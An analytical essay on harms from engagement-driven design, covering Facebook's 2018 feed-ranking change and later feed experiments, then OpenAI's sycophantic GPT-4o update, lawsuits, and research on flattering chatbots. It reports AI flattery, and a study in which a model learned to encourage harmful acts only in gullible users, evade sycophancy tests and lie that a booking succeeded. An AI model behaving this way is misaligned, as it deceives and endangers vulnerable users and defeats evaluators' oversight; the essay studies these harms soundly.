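Facebook announced the new ranking in January 2018, with a measure of success called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen people's bonds and improve their well-being, because research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for them than interacting with other people. Mosseri (2018), then in charge of the News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the system would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher up.

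*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report that draws on internal documents, describes a less public motive, the fear among staff that users might eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. The two motives were compatible. In a training video, one employee mentioned both an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and the risk that people would abandon an app that was bad for them. Zuckerberg had also said publicly that the change would be good for the business in the long term.

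Zuckerberg predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook, and Mosseri warned publishers that fewer people would see their posts. Nieman Lab (2018), a journalism site at Harvard, predicted that news publishers that relied on Facebook for traffic would suffer. In the first half of 2018, BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13 per cent compared with the previous six months, and traffic to Topix, a site for local community forums, fell by 53 per cent. Facebook wanted people to watch less professional video, but the publishers' lost income was a foreseen side effect.

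Staff had little more than a month to choose the weights, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the same documents. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and studied experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments. The result was this scale:

| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
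|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 according to Metz, 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the people involved were only members of the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. The Knight First Amendment Institute interprets this adjustment as a deliberate attempt to favour friends, even if that reduced short-term engagement. But the adjustment was the same for a friendly conversation and a quarrel. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so a five-word insult could earn as many points as a message of condolence.

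Much of the change worked as intended. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz, citing an internal note, reports that people spent more time looking at the News Feed. The two reports may use different measures.

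### How publishers and parties adapted

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that his company's most divisive articles were spreading furthest. One, titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Articles about animals and self-care did badly. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to produce bad material.

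BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had an interest in blaming the algorithm, but Facebook's researchers found a similar pattern. In a memo that November, one of them reported that links to BuzzFeed received more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed to other popular publishers. The researcher warned that some publishers would put profit ahead of their readers' well-being.

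Political parties told Facebook that they had adapted too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative, according to an internal report from April 2019. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents received the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

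These accounts help show how the incentive worked, but they are poor evidence of how much it changed politics. The Polish figure is one team's own estimate, and a party that wanted to attack its rivals anyway could conveniently blame the algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite research by the company Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish social and political debate rose by 43 per cent in 15 months. But that period began after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which could easily have caused such a rise. The tracking company NewsWhip found divisive topics and angry reactions prominent on Facebook some 14 months after the change, but Nieman Lab cautions that the same articles might have done well without help from the algorithm.

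### The corrections

Facebook corrected the ranking one part at a time. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Staff later focused on "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that people were likely to comment on or share as the posts passed along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook reduced it for civic and health topics. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

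Facebook was also slow to change the weight of the angry emoji. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post report (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), describes how the weight changed. From 2017 Facebook counted every reaction emoji as five likes, on the theory that it showed a stronger emotional response. Zuckerberg encouraged people to use the angry emoji to show dislike, though this would have led Facebook to show them similar posts more often. The company cut all the reactions to four likes in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts, but a plan to give different emotions different weights fell through at the last minute. In 2020 the company cut all the reactions to 1.5 likes, and that September it cut the angry emoji to zero. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing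 content and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argues that the Post should have described an unintended consequence rather than a plan to make people angry, because all five new emojis had the same extra weight. The click counts support this objection. In 2020 people clicked the angry emoji 429 million times a week and the "love" emoji 11 billion times. At five points each, the angry emoji would have contributed about 2 billion points and the love emoji 55 billion. Comments and reshares, worth up to 30 points, probably did more to spread divisive posts than the angry emoji.

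Another safeguard let Facebook halve the score of a post that its systems judged harmful, but this failed when the score was extremely high. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that a few posts scored as much as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of a feed.

Facebook responded faster when the ranking change reduced use of its app. In April 2018 it found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries for a strategy that combined MSI with more video. The angry emoji, which did not lower MSI, kept its extra weight for two more years.

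Facebook says that no ranking system is free of such problems. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that Facebook has a team to find and reduce the damage. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because Facebook had already counted likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested several versions before launch. Andy Stone, a spokesman, pointed out that some partisan divisions in America had been growing long before Facebook existed.

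In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. According to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), later changes to the algorithm made news less visible. Some researchers worry that such changes have the side effect of making users easier to mislead, because people who see more news tend to know more and hold fewer false beliefs.

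### What Facebook could have known, and when

Part of the harm was foreseeable in January 2018, when there was already evidence that a large reward for comments would attract provocative posts. In his announcement, Mosseri promised to keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting, so Facebook already knew that publishers write for the algorithm. A Facebook employee had also warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague had replied, "It's possible." According to a 2017 report described by Nieman Lab (2021), highly political publishers were especially good at provoking their readers' anger.

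Facebook would have found it much harder to predict that parties in several countries would change their campaigns. It ran three tests on a subset of users before launch, but publishers and parties had no reason to change what they wrote for such a small audience. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, said the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire. That would excuse failing to predict the size of the effect, but not failing to look for it afterwards.

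*Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* describes an internal Facebook presentation from May 2018 called "Is Ranking Good?" Its author answered "Probably", but argued that ranked feeds let bad content spread further. Gizmodo's *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users* quotes an employee's note, apparently from the same presentation, which says this happens because problematic content is often more engaging. That summer, repeated surveys found that many users thought the quality of their feeds had declined. By April 2019, after the memo of November 2018 and the report on political parties, Facebook's researchers had foreseen the side effect, and by April 2020 Stepanov had presented proposed remedies to Zuckerberg.

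None of this shows that Facebook wanted angry users. It would presumably have been just as pleased with 16,000 friendly comments. But from 2019 it kept a system that its researchers had linked to a specific harm, and under the doctrine of double effect it needed a serious enough reason to do so. It turned out to have hardly any reason to keep the extra weight on the angry emoji, because users were just as active after the weight went to zero. It kept the downstream boost because of the engagement it might lose. Zuckerberg's condition meant that any wider remedy had to preserve the same interactions that had encouraged the divisive posts.

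### What ranking changes in the feed

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed, a comparison that internal documents cannot provide. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each of them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, which a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

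Tweets chosen by the engagement ranking expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Both feeds belonged to the same person, so that person's choice of whom to follow cannot fully explain the difference.

Participants also said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, they slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18 standard deviations). Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with engagement ranking, so time spent is a poor proxy for what people say they want to read about politics.

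One remedy is to rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten they most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. When the team broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed was much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. A platform could choose from far more than 20 tweets, so the results might differ in practice.

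Chronological feeds also have drawbacks. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. But users on both platforms saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources.

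### What people feel

In Milli and colleagues' audit, tweets from the engagement ranking made people feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents and 0.27 standard deviations angrier. They also made people slightly happier, sadder and more anxious. The team had expected readers to be happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms keep the versions of a ranking that bring people back. Participants reported their feelings right after reading each tweet, and those feelings may fade quickly.

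*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hostile posts have this effect over several days. In summer 2024, the researchers recruited 1,256 American users of X (formerly Twitter), who installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. The extension changed nothing for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts down in some participants' feeds and added flagged posts to others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

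The day after the experiment, people who saw fewer flagged posts felt warmer towards the other party by 2.11 points on a 100-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more felt colder by 2.48 points (0.17 to 4.79). These effects are small and the intervals come close to zero, but the two experiments support each other because reducing and increasing exposure had opposite effects. In surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about 5 points among people who saw fewer flagged posts and rose by about 5 among those who saw more. By the final survey, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on emotions.

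In the experiment, moving hostile posts down had no statistically significant effect on how often people visited X, reshared posts or marked them as favourites. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that a platform could probably do the same with little loss of business. This is less certain than they suggest, because the reshare rate was 0.46 per cent in the treated group and 0.74 per cent in the control group. The difference could be chance, but if it were real, a company that counts reshares would care about it.

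### What people believe

Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation in surveys up to three months after the experiment began. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* describes two related experiments with Meta that did not change attitudes either. One removed reshared posts, and the other reduced posts from like-minded sources. Many people took these results as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence.

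Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found an effect by switching the algorithm on for some users as well as off for others. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

People who switched to the algorithm used X more and became more conservative on several current issues. For example, 25.2 per cent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. On an index of all the policy and current-events questions, they moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Their party allegiance and hostility to the other party did not change. Among people who already used the algorithm, switching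 it off had no significant effect on any of these opinions.

The accounts that people followed help to explain the asymmetry. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and less than half as many by news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, and those accounts would stay in their feeds if they switched back. Turning off an algorithm after years of use therefore does not restore the feed someone would have had without it. People who had chosen the chronological feed may be unusual, which would weaken the comparison. The results held after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but the researchers could not measure traits such as a desire for control.

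It is unclear whether anyone at X intended the conservative shift. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, and Elon Musk had bought the company in 2022. But they cite a study that found the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners. The shift could be a side effect of showing people popular posts, since posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average.

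### Why the results differ

The experiments changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues reduced exposure to one kind of hostile post by 91 per cent, and hostility to the other party fell slightly. Gauthier and colleagues switched users between two complete feeds that both contained a lot of politics, and hostility to the other party did not change. The experiments also measured different outcomes. An opinion about a current investigation is easier to shift in seven weeks than party loyalty, and feelings immediately after reading a tweet are easier to shift than either.

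Guess and colleagues ran their experiment during the 2020 election, after Facebook had reduced the downstream boost for civic topics and around the time it set the angry emoji's weight to zero. Their results therefore apply to a partly corrected algorithm, not to the one Facebook launched in 2018.

Most importantly, all these experiments changed only some users' feeds. A participant whose feed became chronological in 2020 still read posts by people who had spent years learning what the algorithm rewarded. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that American politicians had become less civil because uncivil posts received more attention. If engagement ranking does harm mainly by changing what people write, both groups in such an experiment suffer that harm, and comparing them will not detect it.

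Facebook's own trials had the same limitation. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan, describes a month-long test of three ways to reduce inflammatory posts in countries at risk of violence. The test covered 4 per cent of users, a quarter of them in the control group. To measure how producers adapt, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole countries or language communities, much as the Perth trial assigned whole schools, and wait long enough for producers to notice.

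## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI made a mistake with ChatGPT similar to Facebook's, but noticed it within days rather than years. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores used to train the chatbot, and the new version praised almost any idea users shared. This is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user regardless of merit. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release. Families have since sued the company over deaths and delusions that they attribute to the same model, GPT-4o.

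### From training to rollback

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair, that it had wanted to make the chatbot's personality "feel more intuitive and effective across a variety of tasks".

OpenAI described the training in more detail on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains the model on several reward signals, which reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave) and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to the model's memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened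 the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose training uses only two signals, the primary signal and user approval, and approval has a share w of the total weight. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9.

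Candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

Flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The totals are equal when 0.6w = 0.2, so the flattering reply scores higher once approval carries more than one third of the weight. At a weight of 0.2, the candid reply scores 0.74 to the flattering reply's 0.66, but at 0.4 it scores 0.68 to 0.72.

Suppose two teams each propose a new signal with a weight of 0.2, and both signals happen to favour agreeable replies as strongly as approval does. Each team can test its signal on its own and find that the candid reply still wins. But if the company adopts both signals, their combined weight is 0.4 and the flattering reply wins.

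Before release, the new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It therefore had to weigh good results against a few testers' impressions. It relied on the results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

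The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. OpenAI's tests compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. If flattery gets a thumbs-up in training, it will probably get one in the test as well. The A/B test of version 12 of Meta's chatbot had revealed a faulty proxy because people used the chatbot less, whereas OpenAI's test users liked what its proxy had produced.

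OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained publicly almost at once. The company said the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday it tried to reduce the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

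### What employees told the New York Times

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It adds three points to OpenAI's own account.

OpenAI mentioned "usage patterns" only in passing, as something its A/B tests measure. According to the Times, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure of success by April 2025. OpenAI's engineers A/B tested the best few of many candidate versions. Four employees said that people preferred the replies of the winner, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. If so, OpenAI partly optimised for engagement by selecting HH. A spokeswoman said that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and looks at return visits because they show that people find ChatGPT useful.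 That is often true, but people also return to someone who flatters them, so OpenAI cannot tell from return visits alone whether ChatGPT is being useful or flattering.

The accounts also differ on what the testers said. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the channel was not part of the formal testing, but they give very different impressions of what the company knew when it released the update.

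The last difference concerns the rollback, which OpenAI said had returned users to a version with more balanced behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that this version, called GG and dating from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The company kept GG because going back further would have meant losing GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

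### What flattering advice does to people

Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as "Nice is the capital of France". In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether models approve of what users have done. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of behaviour, and had another language model judge the replies.

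When people asked for general advice, human respondents endorsed their actions 39 per cent of the time. The models' rate was 48 per cent higher, apparently in percentage points, which would make it about 87 per cent. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

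Such approval is often hard to recognise. One person asked whether it was wrong to have told a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed when they weren't. A model replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship (Stanford University, 2026).

These percentages count only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action, which for the typical model were 885 of the 3,027 replies to general requests. The 87 per cent is therefore a share of those replies, not of all its advice. The comparison with people is also open to question. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised methodological questions in a letter to Science, quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says (2026). In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accepted that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the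 same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each.

The team then tested the effects of such replies in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. Each participant received replies that either approved or disapproved of one side's behaviour in a conflict. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how far that side was in the right and how willing they would be to apologise or otherwise make amends.

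| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | 62% higher with approval | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Participant's own past conflict, eight-round live chat (800 people) | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three, where willingness to make amends fell by about half a point out of seven. In their letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of participants who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read approving ones. Neither a warm tone nor labelling the adviser as an AI significantly changed people's judgements.

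Participants also rated the approving replies as 9 to 15 per cent better, trusted the model more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. This supports the reward-weight example's assumption that approval scores favour flattery. It is weaker evidence for the "dependence" in the article's title, because the team asked people after one session whether they would use the model again but did not track whether they did. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may come from disapproving replies making people more contrite. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, and the 11 models' rates do not show how newer models behave.

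### Emotional reliance on ChatGPT

A month before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of people who turn to ChatGPT for company or comfort. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) summarises both. In the first, OpenAI ran automated classifiers over nearly 40 million interactions and surveyed some of the users. The vast majority of conversations had no signs of affection, empathy or support. Even among the heaviest users of the voice feature, these signs were common only in a small group, whose members were more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend.

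For the second study, MIT's researchers ran a four-week randomised trial with nearly 1,000 people, who used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. The engaging voice did not leave people worse off than text or the neutral voice. People who had personal conversations were lonelier but, at moderate use, less emotionally dependent than those who had impersonal ones. People who used the chatbot for longer each day had worse outcomes. But the researchers did not control how long people used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Both studies covered only adults in the United States who wrote in English, and relied heavily on people's reports of their own feelings.

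The authors warned that because emotional use is concentrated in so few people, it may not show up in averages for the whole platform. The same is true of harm. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at 560,000 people. Some people develop psychosis anyway, so the figure does not measure how many were ill because of ChatGPT. But an ordinary A/B test could reveal little about such users. A test group of 10,000 people would include about seven of them, too few for their ratings to move the average much. They might also be giving a thumbs-up to the replies that were making them worse.

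### Models that learned whom to flatter

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) presented laboratory evidence of this danger. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the model had learned to encourage them.

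The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users respond this way. The background notes for these users suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the therapist, while the other 98 per cent were independent and rewarded sound advice. The model learned to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged the susceptible users and still advised everyone else properly. Its scores on published tests of sycophancy were no different from the original model's, because those tests did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

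The remedies only partly worked. Adding conventional safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the mix. The team also had a second model veto harmful conversations before they entered the training data. In a setting where a flight booking had failed, this stopped the chatbot from falsely telling users that the booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk them out of the trip instead.

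The experiment shows that training on thumbs-up ratings can lead a model to single out susceptible users, even when only a few people reward it. It does not show that GPT-4o did this, and nobody at OpenAI has described it doing so. The researchers used simulated users because of the cost and ethical problems of using real ones, and designed them to reward harmful replies. They also trained only on ratings, whereas OpenAI used ratings as one signal among several.

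### The lawsuits over deaths and delusions

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical information about suicide. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

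In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reports the claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". GPT-4o first came out in May 2024, so this allegation concerns an earlier decision than the release of HH, which was in use for only a few days. In December, according to a second Fortune report (2025), the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that the chatbot intensified the paranoid delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself.

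In February 2026, a California court ordered twelve of the cases to proceed together in San Francisco (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). By July, there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

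Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, and Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, but also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that it worked to manipulate users and make them dependent. A suit over the death of Mathias Habib, aged 15, was filed the same week. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental illness and allege that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Two other plaintiffs say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis.

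OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. In a court filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company calls the death a tragedy but says that ChatGPT did not cause it. According to OpenAI, the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and he had told it that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also blames his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product, in a passage of the filing quoted by Futurism. In a similar case, however, the plaintiffs' lawyers call the death one of the "foreseeable consequences" of inadequate testing, according to Tech Justice Law.

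The point about his earlier suicidal thoughts is serious, because a court has to decide what ChatGPT added to a danger that already existed. The 100 referrals help OpenAI less if other replies in the same conversations undermined them, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations. The claim of "unforeseeable use" is the weakest part of the defence, because OpenAI already tested its models' answers to questions about suicide before each release. It would have had no reason to do this if it did not expect people to ask such questions.

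None of this establishes that sycophancy caused any particular death. In early 2026, lawyers writing on the legal commentary site Mondaq noted that the court in the Raine case had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether the product was defective or whether it caused the harm. The families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco on 1 December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026).

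### When OpenAI could have known

The flattery was foreseeable before OpenAI trained HH. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's own Model Spec discouraged the behaviour, and the company admits it had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Meng's letter calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of this kind of training. That is easier to write in 2026, but Williams and colleagues had already tested thumbs-up training in 2024. With reasonable care, OpenAI would have run a sycophancy test before release, and work on one was already under way.

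After the testers' warnings, the flattery was either foreseen or still only foreseeable, depending on whose account is right. If the company had heard only that the model felt slightly off, it had a reason to investigate but had not foreseen the flattery. If the testers were discussing sycophancy by name, as the three employees said, some staff had foreseen it. The people who approved the release had foreseen it too only if that discussion reached them.

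By Sunday 27 April everyone involved knew about the flattery. OpenAI's quick response is good evidence that flattery itself was not its aim, since a company that wanted a flattering chatbot would have had little reason to withdraw one its test users liked. But if GG was also sycophantic, and Altman knew it, the remaining flattery was a foreseen side effect as long as GG stayed in use. Under the doctrine of double effect, better mathematics and coding would justify that flattery only if these gains were worth the harm and OpenAI could not have kept them with less flattery.

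The more serious harms have a longer history. In 2020 Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, was using OpenAI's technology, and some of its users became deeply attached to their companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human had and was revealing mysteries of the universe.

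OpenAI therefore had reason to expect that an emotionally engaging chatbot would harm some vulnerable people, though not to know how many or how badly. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. A company can be to blame for harms it misses because of what it chose to look for.

The states' claim that OpenAI set out to make users dependent needs more evidence. OpenAI's use of return rates shows that it wanted people to come back, and its choice of HH shows that this influenced which version it released. Neither shows that anyone wanted people to come back because they could not stop.

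### Users who preferred the warmer model

GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists working with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users disliked GPT-5. They told OpenAI that it was colder, and they felt as if they had lost a friend.

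Their loss was a foreseeable side effect of the safety improvements. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression and anxiety. Some OpenAI employees argued at the time that adults should be free to use such an app. In October 2025 Altman took a similar position, announcing that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users can now choose its personality, such as "candid" or "friendly".

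Letting people choose a chatbot's manner is a good answer when they know what they are choosing. Someone who picks a friendly chatbot can easily tell that it is friendly, but not whether its praise is deserved. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "honest". Users who ask for warmth have not agreed to bad advice about a marriage or a delusion.

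However, a chatbot may be able to be warm without being sycophantic. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, undeserved approval changed people's judgements but a warm tone did not, and in the MIT trial an engaging voice did no more harm than a neutral one. Neither experiment followed people who had relied on a chatbot for many months, but both suggest that OpenAI could restore much of the friendliness users missed without bringing back the flattery.

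The company's commercial aims may make that harder. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. If a team must meet such a target, and mildly flattering versions keep winning its A/B tests, it will be under pressure to release one, even though the result is now foreseeable.

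## Chatbots trained to change political opinions

Facebook and OpenAI tuned their systems largely for how people used them, and any change in users' beliefs was a side effect. In recent experiments on political persuasion, researchers have instead tuned chatbots to change beliefs. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) describes the largest of these experiments. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive usually also made them less accurate, although the training did not reward falsehood.

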